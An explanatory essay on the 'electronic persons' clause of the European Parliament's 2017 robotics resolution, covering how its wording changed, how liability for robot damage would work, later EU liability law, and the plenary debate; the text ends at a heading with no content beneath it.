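# The "electronic persons" clause in the European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution: what it said and how it was read

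## What paragraph 59(f) says, and how its wording changed

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament, the elected chamber of the European Union, adopted a resolution on how civil law should deal with robots, and above all on who should pay when they cause damage. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group, was its rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report and steers it to the vote. The resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), has 68 paragraphs and an annex, and much of it concerns driverless cars, care robots, drones, jobs and data protection. Its best-known passage is the electronic persons clause, paragraph 59(f), which is one item in a list. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider whether some robots might one day have a legal status of their own.

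Defenders of the clause described it as a way to assign liability, comparable to the legal personality that lets a company owe money in its own name. Much of the press and many critics read it as a step towards robot rights, the idea that robots should hold legal or moral claims for their own sake. The first evidence for either reading is the wording, which changed a good deal between Delvaux's draft of May 2016 and the final vote.

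### The clause, phrase by phrase

In the clause, Parliament raised the possibility of a special legal status for robots "in the long run". Under it, "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could become electronic persons, "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The clause also mentions "possibly applying electronic personality" to cases where a robot makes autonomous decisions or deals with third parties on its own.

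Paragraph 59(f) gives no date for "in the long run". In paragraph 51, Parliament asked for legislation on questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, but it is hard to tell whether the long run falls inside that period or begins after it. "At least" sets a minimum, so robots below the "most sophisticated" might qualify too. Paragraph 1 lists the traits of a "smart robot" (it gains autonomy through sensors or data exchange, adapts to its surroundings, has some physical body and is not biologically alive), but Parliament gave no scale for ranking smart robots by sophistication.

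Paying for damage is the only duty in the clause. The second half is vaguer and broader, because it covers situations rather than types of machine, and a robot can deal with third parties without injuring anyone. For example, Recital AG, one of the "whereas" paragraphs that open the resolution and give its reasons, concerns machines that choose a business partner, negotiate terms and conclude a contract. The word "possibly" makes this half more tentative than the first. *Civil law rules on robotics*, the staff summary on the European Parliament's legislative database, omits the second half and keeps only the part about damage.

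Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties in one's own name. A legal person can own property, owe debts, sue and be sued. Lawyers distinguish natural persons, who are human beings, from legal persons, which are entities such as companies to which the law gives that capacity. A company can sign a lease without having feelings or moral standing, but it does not have every right a human being has. It cannot marry or vote, for example. Legislators can therefore grant only some legal rights and duties, for a particular purpose. A status called "electronic person" could in principle carry anything from one duty to a long list of rights.

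### What Parliament asked the Commission to do

Parliament cannot normally propose EU laws itself. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it may ask the Commission for a proposal by a majority of all its members, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. In paragraph 65 Parliament used this power to request a directive, a law that sets a result and leaves each member state to write it into national law. Genethique's *European Parliament*, an article published on a campaigning site before the plenary vote, wrongly stated that the initiative "obliges" the Commission to produce binding directives, then correctly stated that the Commission could refuse if it justified its decision.

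The clause is one step further from law than the request for a directive, because paragraph 59 concerns the impact assessment, the study of likely effects that the Commission makes before it proposes legislation. Parliament called on the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of "all possible legal solutions", and gave six examples, lettered (a) to (f). The first five deal with compulsory insurance, compensation funds (money set aside in advance for victims), limited liability for people who pay into them, the design of the funds, and a register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth deals with electronic personality, which the Commission could have studied and rejected while still doing everything Parliament asked in paragraph 59.

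The clause's position at the end of the list has little significance. The words "such as" introduce the options without ranking them, and the committee's version had a seventh option, on collective claims by consumers, that is not in the adopted text.

The Annex is better evidence because it describes the directive that Parliament wanted. It covers a common definition of smart robots, their registration, civil liability, access to source code and a charter of ethics. On liability, it recommends enacting an obligatory insurance scheme and a fund to back it, two options that paragraph 59 lists only for study. Neither the Annex nor the annex to Delvaux's draft mentions electronic persons or electronic personality, so the requested directive never included the status, even when the clause's wording was strongest. However, the Annex does not exclude the status, since one passage leaves room for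 "any chosen legal solution".

Other parts of the Annex seem inconsistent with some critics' fears. Parliament called for "kill switches" in the model licence for designers, and in the licence for users it gave people "the right to expect a robot to perform" any task for which its makers designed it. In the code for engineers, it treated "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents", but that sentence is about research ethics, so it is weaker evidence of who pays damages.

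### The reasons in the recitals

Recitals AB to AF set out the argument for considering new rules. In recital AB, the European Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, the less they can be treated as simple tools in someone's hands, which calls the ordinary liability rules into question. Recital AC concerns what robots are "in the light of the existing legal categories" and whether they need a new one. Under present law, as described in recital AD, a robot cannot itself be liable, but a victim can claim from a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. These people may also face strict liability, a duty to compensate that requires proof of damage and its cause but not of fault. Recital AE adds that the rules on defective products and on harmful use already apply to robots. According to recital AF, however, the traditional rules "will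 not suffice" where a robot makes autonomous decisions, because they would not identify the party who must pay.

The concern is that a victim may have nobody to sue. Only recital AC goes further and raises the question of which legal category robots belong to.

Recital AD weakens the argument because it allows a manufacturer or owner to be strictly liable, which gives the victim someone to sue however unpredictable the robot is. Recitals AH and AI partly answer this objection. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, the victim must prove a defect, and a robot that learns from its own experience may cause harm that nobody can trace to one. But a legislator could close that gap by widening strict liability for humans, without creating a new kind of person. The recitals therefore support the need for some reform much better than they support electronic personhood.

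Recital AA, which is relevant to the robot rights reading, defines autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control, and describes it as "of a purely technological nature". The definition does not require consciousness, feelings or a will.

Paragraph 56 says that, "at least at the present stage", "the responsibility must lie with a human ...". This fits the phrase "long run" in paragraph 59(f). Parliament did not rule out that robots might bear responsibility later.

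### Delvaux's draft

The clause first appeared as paragraph 31(f) of the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, dated 31 May 2016, which Delvaux presented to the Legal Affairs Committee. This version went further than the final one. The most sophisticated robots were to be electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage. The committee added the words "in the long run" and "possibly", kept the obligation and dropped the rights.

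The draft clause names one obligation and no rights. Paragraph 31(b) of the same draft, on the compensation fund, gives the best indication of the rights Delvaux had in mind. Besides paying victims, the fund was to allow "various financial operations in the interests of the robot", such as investments, donations and payments to robots for their services. These are property rights of the sort a company has. The draft contains no right to continued existence or decent treatment, and its licence for designers already included the kill switches. Still, "in the interests of the robot" is an odd phrase for financial arrangements, and readers who took it literally had some basis in the text.

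The committee cut this second purpose but kept the "not only" that introduced the first. In the adopted paragraph 59(b), the fund "would not only serve the purpose of guaranteeing compensation" for uninsured damage, but no "but also" follows. Read literally, this means the fund has a further, unstated purpose, though the wording is more likely the result of hurried editing.

Four other passages changed in ways that affect how one reads the clause.

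Draft recital L concerns Asimov's Laws, the rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Delvaux wrote that the laws had to be treated as directed at designers, producers and operators "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware". The adopted version, recital T, drops this condition and directs the laws at humans even where a robot has built-in autonomy and learns by itself. The condition was the draft's only reference to self-awareness, so dropping it removed the only link between a robot's legal position and an inner life. The draft had linked self-awareness to duties, since Asimov's Laws would have required a self-aware robot to obey orders and avoid harming people.

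In draft recital S, Delvaux called for rules on how a machine can be "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts, and described the question "whether robots should possess a legal status" as increasingly urgent. Recital AB, which replaced it, omits both points and refers instead to clarity about "the legal liability of various actors" where nobody can trace the cause to a particular human.

Draft recital T raised the question of whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether they needed a new category with its own implications for "the attribution of rights and duties". The committee removed the list and the words about rights and duties, but kept the new category in recital AC without specifying what it would contain.

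The change to draft paragraph 28 is the most important of the four because it altered the logic of the scheme. Delvaux had proposed that the greater a robot's autonomy, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". If a care robot that had learned a great deal on its own injured a patient, its learning would have reduced the responsibility of its maker and owner. Someone else would have had to bear the rest, and an electronic person would have been the obvious candidate. The adopted paragraph 56 reverses this, so that the greater a robot's autonomy and the longer its training, "the greater the responsibility of its trainer". Humans keep all the responsibility and the scheme no longer needs an electronic person, but the clause stayed in the list as an idea for later.

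Smaller edits point in the same direction. The table sets some of them side by side.

| Subject | Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Adopted resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue to address | "robots' civil liability" | "civil liability for damage caused by robots" |
| Shortcoming of the traditional rules | They will not "activate a robot's liability" | They will not "give rise to legal liability for damage caused by a robot" |
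| Decisions that robots take | "independent" | "quasi-independent" |
| What the victim must link to the damage under strict liability | The robot's "harmful behaviour" | The robot's "harmful functioning" |
| How a robot acquires skills from people | "education" by a "teacher" | "training" by a "trainer" |
| Condition for limited liability | Robots "endowed with a compensation fund" | People who "contribute to a compensation fund" |

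The draft often describes robots as if they were people, who can be liable, behave, be educated and have money. After the committee's changes, the text more often describes a robot as a machine that causes damage for which others are responsible. However, paragraph 56 still refers to a robot's "harmful behaviour", and the Annex to "the liability of robots".

### When the wording changed, and the votes

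The Legal Affairs Committee made all the changes to the clause before the plenary vote. Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's procedural records, dates amendments in the committee to 26 October 2016. The political groups then negotiated compromise amendments, joint texts that replace several competing proposals. According to Genethique, the committee adopted 64 of them, and number 47, adopted on 12 January 2017, put the new legal status off to "the longer term".

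On the same day the committee approved the whole report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), dated 27 January, contains the clause exactly as the plenary adopted it three weeks later. But its explanatory statement, which members do not vote on, still calls for clarity about the "legal capacity and/or status" of robots, a phrase carried over from Delvaux's draft of May 2016.

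The plenary removed the committee's passages on a possible tax on robots' work and on a general basic income, but it left the clause unchanged despite attempts to delete it. The European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of the minutes, lists separate roll-call votes on recitals AB, AC, AD and AF, so at least some members thought the reasoning about robots' status and liability worth contesting. The plenary adopted all four recitals in the committee's wording.

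The minutes also record that the resolution needed a qualified majority and that it passed. The published counts conflict. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* gives 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, while the European Parliament's legislative database gives 451, 138 and 20. Parltrack repeats the database's figures in a copy of its summary, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Parliament then had 751 seats, so a majority of all members was 376 votes, and both counts exceed that. Members were voting on the resolution as a whole, so neither count measures support for electronic persons.

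### A duty to pay and a right to own

The committee deleted the word "rights" from the clause, but it may not have removed every right. A robot that had to make good damage would need money to pay for it. If the robot itself owned that money, it would need a right to hold property, and probably a right to defend that property in court.

Another reading is that the money could belong to the people who paid it in, or to a fund with its own managers, and the robot's name could do little more than identify the account. In paragraph 59(e), Parliament wrote of the link between a robot and "its fund" and wanted the register to show the contributors' names, but it did not state who would own the fund.

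The second half of the clause makes the narrow reading harder to defend. If electronic personality applied to a robot that makes contracts, the robot would presumably have rights under them as well as obligations. Like a company's rights, these would be useful to the other parties and would not require anyone to believe that the robot has interests of its own. Parliament also left open whether an electronic person's liability would replace that of its maker and owner or add to it.

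## How an electronic person would have paid for damage

In the recitals, Parliament worried about accidents in which a self-learning robot injures someone, nobody was careless and the victim cannot prove a defect. It offered the remedies in paragraphs 57 to 59 as ways to deal with such accidents.

### How wide the gap was

The European Commission later set up an independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. Its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, gives an example of such an accident. A hospital uses a surgical robot, and its staff take every precaution. The robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen, for reasons unrelated to its condition on delivery, and harms a patient. The patient might get nothing, although the hospital would have had to pay if a surgeon on its staff had made a comparable mistake, because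 employers are liable for their employees' mistakes (vicarious liability).

Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, argued in Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018) that liability under the 1985 directive is not really strict. To decide whether a product is defective, a court weighs the cost of precautions against the size and probability of the harm, which is much the same test as for negligence. That test is hard to apply to the software of a driverless car. Comparing the software with a human driver is difficult because the two have different kinds of accident. If a court compared it with rival software instead, only the best product on the market would pass, and every other manufacturer would pay for all the accidents its cars caused.

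The gap in liability law was narrower than the recitals suggest. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, called such gaps "often overstated". The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found that national laws already gave victims at least basic protection, and that existing strict liability for motor vehicles would most likely cover driverless cars. Machines outside any strict liability regime are more difficult. In one of the group's examples, a robot that carries heavy parts around a factory leaves the building and runs into a passer-by. The insurer ERGO (2026) describes liability for autonomous systems as much more complex than liability for a machine that an employee operates wrongly.

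### Insurance, a fund and a register

Parliament's first remedy, in paragraph 57, was compulsory insurance modelled on car insurance. Car insurance covers human mistakes, but Parliament wanted robot insurance to account for everyone in the chain who might be responsible. This would help victims because an insurer could pay them first and argue with the programmer or the manufacturer later. Under paragraph 59(a), producers or owners would buy the policy.

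Insurance can also make accidents rarer. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a paper on insurance for AI, points out that car insurers advise drivers on safety and give discounts to those who follow the advice. Premiums tied to safety standards could give AI developers a similar incentive.

The fund in paragraph 58 would pay for damage that no insurance covers. Paragraph 59(d) leaves the Commission to decide whether to have one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, and whether contributors should pay a single fee when a robot goes on the market or regular amounts during its working life. A single fee would be simpler, but it could not rise after a run of accidents.

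Under paragraph 59(c), a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user could have limited liability if they contributed to a compensation fund or jointly took out insurance. The cap on what they might owe would give them a reason to take part, and victims would get a reliable source of money in return. Anyone dealing with a robot could look up the limits on claims for property damage in the register described in paragraph 59(e).

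Only paragraph 59(f) treats the robot itself as a debtor, a provision that fits rather badly with the rest. Neither of the funds in paragraph 59(d) belongs to a single robot. If a robot's debts were paid from a fund it shared with thousands of others, it would have no money of its own, and the arrangement would be ordinary collective insurance. Chesterman made the same point, writing that if payments came from a central fund, personality "would be a mere formality".

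### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a delivery robot starts a fire in a warehouse. The fire causes €800,000 of property damage and injures people whose claims total €300,000. The robot is uninsured, and its fund holds €500,000.

Under paragraph 31(c) of Delvaux's draft, claims for property damage could not exceed the limits of the fund, while other claims had no such ceiling. The injured people would be entitled to their full €300,000, and the property owners to €500,000 at most. The actual payouts would depend on which claims the fund paid first and on whether the ceiling was the size of the fund before the accident or the money left in it after other claims, but the draft specified neither.

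| | Fund pays for property first | Fund pays for injuries first, ceiling stays at €500,000 | Fund pays for injuries first, ceiling falls to what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund pays for injuries | €0 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Fund pays for property | €500,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Liable makers, owners or users pay | €300,000 | €300,000 | €0 |
| Property owners bear | €300,000 | €300,000 | €600,000 |

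The first two columns apply only if a maker, owner or user is liable for whatever the fund does not pay. Delvaux's draft made strict liability the rule but did not specify who would be liable. If the law identified nobody, the injured people in the first column would have no one to sue, even though their claim would be unlimited.

The adopted text is less specific, since paragraph 59(c) no longer separates property damage from injury and sets no ceiling. In paragraph 52, Parliament asked that the law not restrict damages, except for property, "on the sole grounds that damage is caused by a non-human agent", so the injured people would probably keep their €300,000. However, a legislator could argue that a ceiling was a reward for paying into the fund and had nothing to do with the robot being non-human, in which case paragraph 52 would not prevent it. The adopted text doesn't give enough information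 to work out the property owners' share. It is also unclear whether a contributor would need both the fund and the insurance to qualify for the ceiling, or only one of them.

Suppose the robot is an electronic person. If its liability is added to the humans' liability, nothing in the table changes, because the fund is already paying out everything it has. If its liability replaces theirs, the victims have claims of €1.1 million against a debtor with €500,000, and €600,000 goes unpaid. If the fund were empty, the victims would receive nothing despite winning in court.

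The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies likewise concluded that a legal personality made up only of duties is possible in theory but has no practical use, since damages have to come out of someone's assets. The group imagined a driverless car that was liable in place of its operator. Somebody would have to pay the car's insurance premiums or give it assets. If the money ran short, victims would seek compensation from whoever benefited from the car. If the car had enough to pay what victims get under existing rules, its legal personality would make no real difference.

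Under Delvaux's draft, a robot could have earned some of the money it owed for damage through payments for its services. The adopted text left out that passage, so all the money would have had to come from human contributions.

### How far a robot resembles a company

The defenders' comparison with a company works fairly well for the legal machinery and much less well for the people involved.

A company's assets are separate from those of its shareholders, so a creditor can take the company's van but not normally a shareholder's house. A fund tied to one robot could work the same way, and in the Oxford Law Blogs article Wagner compared contributions to the fund with the minimum capital that some companies must have. Chesterman noted that a limited company usually has to include that status in its name, for example as "Ltd", which warns people who deal with it. People could have learned more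 from Parliament's register than from a label like this.

A warning in a register is useful to people who can act on it. For example, a supplier who sees that a company has little money can ask for payment in advance or refuse the order, but a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no chance to look it up first. The register would therefore suit the second half of the clause, on robots that deal with third parties, better than the first half, on damage. After an accident, it would mainly help the victim find the right fund.

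If a robot could be sued, someone would have to act for it, as directors do for a company when they receive the papers, hire a lawyer and decide whether to settle. Parliament did not name anyone to do this. A legislator could solve the problem by appointing the owner or the manager of the fund, and there are precedents for humans acting for non-human legal persons. Chesterman lists temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador.

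The larger difference between a company and a robot is in their incentives. A company's directors decide how careful it will be, and its shareholders lose money if it is careless. A robot whose fund shrinks after an accident has no reason to take more care. Chesterman makes this argument about criminal fines. Fines on a company are aimed at its human managers, and a fine would affect an AI system's behaviour only if its programmers had made it seek economic gain. The same is true of damages. Contributors would have a reason to build and maintain safer robots if they had to top up the fund, but not if they had paid a single fee at the start.

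### The empty shell

Critics' main legal objection was that manufacturers could use electronic persons to avoid paying for accidents. A company could sell its most dangerous robots as electronic persons, put a little money in each robot's fund and keep the profits, while victims could claim only what was in the fund. Manufacturers would then have less reason to prevent accidents. Chesterman warned of an incentive to move risk onto electronic persons, and Wagner, in the Oxford Law Blogs article, thought the arrangement would "destroy any incentives to take care".

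When people abuse a company's separate legal personality, a court can disregard it and make them pay, which is known as piercing the corporate veil. But courts do this sparingly, and with a new kind of legal person they may have no precedent to follow. The International Tin Council, an organisation of states that tried to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 with large debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that only the Council was liable. A robot could be a harder case still, because after it had spent some years learning on its own, there might be nobody giving it instructions.

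Legislators could require an electronic person to hold minimum capital or carry insurance, so that it would have some money to pay for damage. Wagner considered insurance the more efficient of the two, but he was not persuaded that it justified creating electronic persons. Victims would still bear any losses above the insured amount, while manufacturers and users would remain protected from liability. He argued in the Oxford Law Blogs article that if legislators want to cap what manufacturers owe, they should debate the cap openly and impose it directly.

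A second reply is that ordinary companies can also be unable to pay for damage. Kovac (2021) discusses the "judgment-proof problem", which arises when someone who causes harm has too little money to pay for it and so has too little reason to be careful. A small robotics start-up might be no more able to pay than a robot with a modest fund. This is a fair point against critics who assume that there is always a solvent manufacturer, but it supports compulsory insurance for the start-up more than legal personality for the robot.

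The most promising reply is that a legislator could give a robot just enough legal personality to hold an insurance policy and answer claims, while leaving everyone else's liability in place so that the status shields no one. Wagner himself saw a use for something like this if people start to assemble robots from hardware and software sold separately, or can alter the safety features. A victim should not have to find out which component failed, and an electronic person would give the victim a single defendant. Its insurer would then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

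That is probably the best argument for the clause, although it depends on a market that was not typical in 2018. A liability rule that creates no new legal person could also provide most of the benefit. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed that when several firms cooperate to supply parts of one system, and the victim can show that one of the parts caused the harm but not which one, each firm should be liable for the whole amount. This might not help someone injured by a robot that a hobbyist had built from unrelated parts, so Wagner's argument still has some force.

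### What EU bodies chose instead

Parltrack lists the Commission's formal reply to the resolution as SP(2017)310. This is probably the paper of 16 May 2017 that National Law Review described as a response to Parliament. That paper's initiatives, none of which requires a robot to have legal personality, concerned product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding.

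In 2019, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies explicitly rejected electronic personality, at least for the purposes of liability. Its advice did not bind the Commission, and it took no position on company law, such as whether an AI could sit on a board. The group agreed with Parliament that the existing rules needed changes, and it kept several of Parliament's other ideas. It considered compulsory insurance suitable where harm could be frequent or severe and the operator might not be able to pay. It also said compensation funds could help victims who had a valid claim but could not collect on it.

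The experts proposed strict liability for the "operator", the person who controls the risk and benefits from the activity, instead of making the robot itself owe compensation, as Parliament had considered. This would apply to technology that could typically cause significant harm in public places. A driverless car may have two operators, the owner who chooses the destination and the company that keeps updating the software. The one with more control over the risk would pay. In the example of the runaway transport robot, the factory would have to compensate the passer-by even if no one there was at fault. For the surgical robot, the group preferred to extend vicarious liability, so that the hospital would be liable for the machine as it is for a surgeon.

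Parliament moved away from the clause in October 2020. In a new resolution on civil liability for AI, it considered legal personality for AI systems unnecessary and asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, with compulsory insurance. It proposed capping compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. The caps would explicitly limit what people and companies paid, as Wagner had recommended, but unlike Delvaux's draft, they also applied to injury claims.

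The Commission did not adopt that scheme. In September 2022 it proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and to prove that someone's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

The EU adopted a new product liability directive in 2024. It replaces the 1985 directive for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, counts as a product. Manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise after a product goes on the market, through updates or learning, while it is still under their control. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The directive thus addresses many of the problems raised in recitals AH and AI of the 2017 resolution, with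 the manufacturer owing the compensation. A victim who cannot show that a defect is likely still has to rely on national law.

### Robots that make contracts

The later EU measures were mostly about accidents and did little to address the problem of machine-made contracts in recital AG. The part of the clause that deals with this problem is now more relevant than the rest, because AI agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

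The law usually treats the machine as a tool of whoever uses it. Chesterman cites high-frequency trading, where algorithms have long made agreements with other algorithms on behalf of ordinary companies. Autonomy makes some cases harder, particularly when the machine makes a mistake, but he thinks courts can resolve them without creating a new legal person. The other party to the contract also has a practical reason to prefer this approach, since the company behind the machine will usually have more money than the machine.

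Company law may offer another route, letting an AI system own property and sign contracts through a company without any statute on electronic persons. Chesterman reports an argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that someone in the United States could form a limited liability company, add an AI system as a member and then resign, which would leave the company with no human members. Chesterman considers this a "somewhat tortured" reading of the law.

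*Legal Personhood as Functional Instrument* (Brensing, 2026) proposes giving AI systems limited legal personality within a two-tier company structure, where they would act through entities tied to a stated purpose. Like the resolution, it starts from harm that nobody can satisfactorily attribute to developers, operators or users. A company structure has an advantage over paragraph 59(f) because company law already has rules on assets, accounts and representation. But it would still need capital or insurance to pay for damage, as an electronic person would.

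Brensing also argues from the premise that nobody can be sure whether an advanced AI system is conscious, which Parliament left out of its case for the clause. The paper treats both this uncertainty and the risk of serious harm as reasons to create new institutions before the questions are settled. Anyone who suspected in 2017 that a liability device would attract arguments about the robot's own moral standing could cite this paper, but it appeared nine years after the resolution and is not evidence of what Parliament intended.

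## What Delvaux and other members of Parliament said it meant

Delvaux spoke about electronic personality several times, from July 2016, about six weeks after her draft, to the plenary debate the day before the vote. She always presented it as an idea for the future and tied it to liability for damage, but she became more cautious about recommending it. Many of her colleagues did not accept her account, and 285 of them voted to delete the clause.

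### Delvaux's interviews

Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, asked Delvaux why intelligent robots needed a new legal status. She answered that more and more robots would make their own decisions or deal with third parties independently, and asked, "Should the owner still be liable for damage caused by his smart robot?" She said an "e-personality" for self-learning robots "could be a possible way forward", but that self-driving cars and drones were more pressing and the new status might be an option "later, in a second step".

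Delvaux was thinking along these lines months before the committee added "in the long run", so the addition was probably not much of a defeat for her. Her question about the owner, however, suggests that an electronic person might pay in the owner's place, which fits the passage in her draft that lowered other people's responsibility as a robot's autonomy grew. Critics who feared that owners and manufacturers would escape liability had better grounds in this interview than in the adopted text.

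In October 2016, an interviewer for Robohub's *The Robot Economy* (2016) asked Delvaux for some of the report's recommendations. She mentioned research ethics committees and a register of robots, but not electronic personality, and she thought some liability questions might become urgent only in 10 to 15 years. The omission suggests that the clause was not what she most wanted to promote, but it is weak evidence because the interview was short and about the economy.

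Her comparison with companies comes from an interview that Parliament's press service first published on 12 January 2017, the day of the committee vote. In the French text, European Parliament's *Mady Delvaux : « Un cadre légal en matière de robotique est nécessaire »* (2017), she described a limited "personnalité électronique", at least for cases that require compensation, on the same principle that already applies to companies. In the slightly weaker English version, in EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots*, the status would be "similar to what we now have for companies", but "not for tomorrow". The editor added a bracketed note on corporate personality to the English version, but Delvaux did not specify which features of a company she had in mind.

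The resolution is vague about timing, but the interview gives some indication of it. Delvaux wanted a legal framework now for robots already on the market or due within 10 to 15 years (the French version has "the next decade"), and she treated electronic personality as a separate matter, so for her the long run began after that period. In the meantime she saw two options, neither of which would make the robot pay. Either the manufacturer would be strictly liable, or there would be tests beforehand and everyone involved would share the cost of compensation.

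She also said in January 2017 that robots "are not human and will never be", and that they may appear to show empathy but cannot feel it. She was rejecting the premise of most arguments for robot rights, that robots could have feelings. Her draft eight months earlier had left open the possibility that robots might one day become self-aware.

### Delvaux and the Commission in the plenary debate

The European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017) is the verbatim record of the debate on 15 February. Its title is in Polish, but it gives the speeches in their original languages. Delvaux began by clarifying that robots are not people, that nobody was proposing to treat them as human, and that the report supported Europe's robotics industry. She again offered a choice between strict liability and an approach based on managing risk. She did not mention electronic personality.

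Nine members then criticised the idea, and in her closing speech Delvaux addressed what she called "la question qui fâche", the sore point. She said the report asked the Commission to study the implications of all the legal solutions under discussion, for the sake of liability and compensation, and did not state that robots should have legal personality. She was surprised that a parliament would refuse to debate ideas that already had books and whole schools of thought behind them. She said she only wanted people to look at the matter calmly, argue, listen and then decide.

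That accurately describes what paragraph 59 asks the Commission to do. But it leaves out the half of the clause about dealing with third parties, and it is more cautious than her answer to Weng, where she called the status a possible way forward. She may have changed her mind or been protecting her text before a close vote. She did not explain her draft's "specific rights" in any of these interviews or speeches.

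Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, spoke for the Commission. He listed EU laws that already applied to robots and acknowledged that complex technology makes it hard to determine who is liable. He said the Commission was consulting on liability for autonomous systems and evaluating the product liability directive, and needed more analysis before deciding whether to legislate. He did not mention electronic persons in either of his two speeches, although the second came after all nine critics had spoken. He therefore did not reject the idea, but he gave members no reason to think the Commission intended to pursue it.

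### Objections about human standing

Arne Gericke, a German member of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), attacked the report most fiercely. He compared it to a cheap novel and called legal personality for robots a bioethical "No-Go". In his view, the text amounted to a "Persönlichkeitsrecht" for robots. In German law, that word normally refers to a right that protects a person's dignity, privacy and reputation, not to legal personality.

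Gericke supported this with a quotation he attributed to paragraph 56, but that paragraph places responsibility on a human. The quotation resembles paragraph 59(f), but he left out "in the long run", the reference to the most sophisticated robots and the duty to make good any damage. He also presented the status as something that had to be created, although the text only lists it as something to study.

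Evelyn Regner, an Austrian member of Delvaux's Socialists and Democrats group (S&D), challenged Gericke. Her microphone was off at first, so the record has only the end of her comparison, in which she pointed out that many forms of company have legal personality. She said the report was clearly about machines and asked whether he had actually read it. Gericke, who had earlier talked about the rights of robots, replied that some passages suggested otherwise. He said they needed correcting so that a car would not end up with legal personality while its manufacturer escaped liability.

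Joëlle Mélin, a French member of the far-right Europe of Nations and Freedom group (ENF), predicted that electronic persons would soon have rights superior to those of fallible humans. As an example, she claimed that there were plans in the United States to stop insuring humans in accidents with autonomous vehicles, which would leave only autonomous vehicles on the road and give Uber a monopoly. Her main concern seems to have been drivers' jobs.

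Marijana Petir, a Croatian member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), had proposed amendments against the clause. She argued that robots are lifeless, man-made objects and that the law must not treat them as equal to people. Regner's point about companies is a fair answer to part of this argument, since a company is not alive either.

In his explanation of vote, published in the European Parliament's *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica* (2017), the Slovak ECR member Branislav Škripek warned against legislating transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. He said that human rights belong only to humans and that giving them to artificial intelligence would violate the order of creation. The clause does not grant human rights, so he was objecting to something Parliament had not proposed.

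No one who defended the report in the debate asked for rights for robots. Only opponents of the clause described it as a matter of robot rights. This is good evidence that its supporters did not intend to create such rights, but it does not refute some opponents' prediction that the status would lead to them.

### Objections about who would pay

Gilles Lebreton, another French ENF member, was happy with compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund. He objected to legal personality because it would free manufacturers and users from all liability, which would please powerful lobbies. His main reason, for which he cited the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, was that a human person has a spiritual existence that no artificial intelligence can match. Petir also made both kinds of argument, and thought that legal status for robots would mean no longer holding their makers or owners responsible.

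Parliament had left this possibility open, and anyone who had read Delvaux's draft or her interview with Weng could reasonably have expected it. The documents therefore supported this objection more than they supported the fear that machines would be given human rights.

Kaja Kallas, an Estonian member of the liberal ALDE group, also worried about misplaced responsibility, but she did not share Lebreton's suspicion of manufacturers. She feared that they would pay too much, whereas he feared that they would pay too little. She wanted people to be active consumers of robots, and thought this impossible "if we shift all the responsibility onto robots or manufacturers". In her view, both strict liability and electronic personality took responsibility away from users. Like Lebreton, she voted to delete the clause.

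Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, insisted that a natural or legal person must stand behind every decision of a robot or intelligent machine, with no gaps in liability. He did not mention the clause directly. Paragraph 56 already gave him most of this, but qualified it with the words "at least at the present stage". According to the European Parliament's minutes, ALDE obtained a separate vote on whether to keep those words, and the plenary kept them.

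### Objections to a new kind of person

Jiří Pospíšil, a Czech EPP member, objected that European law, which comes from Roman law, had distinguished natural persons from legal persons for two thousand years. He said adding another kind would be a revolutionary change, which he did not want to make lightly or without a much longer debate. José Bové, a French Green, argued that the law of persons had so far covered only humans and groups of humans, and he wanted the passage removed.

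Pospíšil's argument depends on whether electronic persons would be a third category, which would break with the old division, or a new type of legal person alongside companies. Parliament left this open. Bové's description fits companies and associations well, but not the temples in India or the river in New Zealand that already have legal personality. Neither objection is about rights for robots, so both members could have accepted that the clause was a liability device and still thought it was a bad idea.

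Others thought it was premature. Dita Charanzová, a Czech ALDE member, said that robots are not humans and "it is pure science fiction to think otherwise". Pavel Svoboda, a Czech EPP member, supported the report as a whole but thought a special legal status looked too far beyond the foreseeable future. Delvaux would presumably have replied that she did not want the status soon either.

### The defenders

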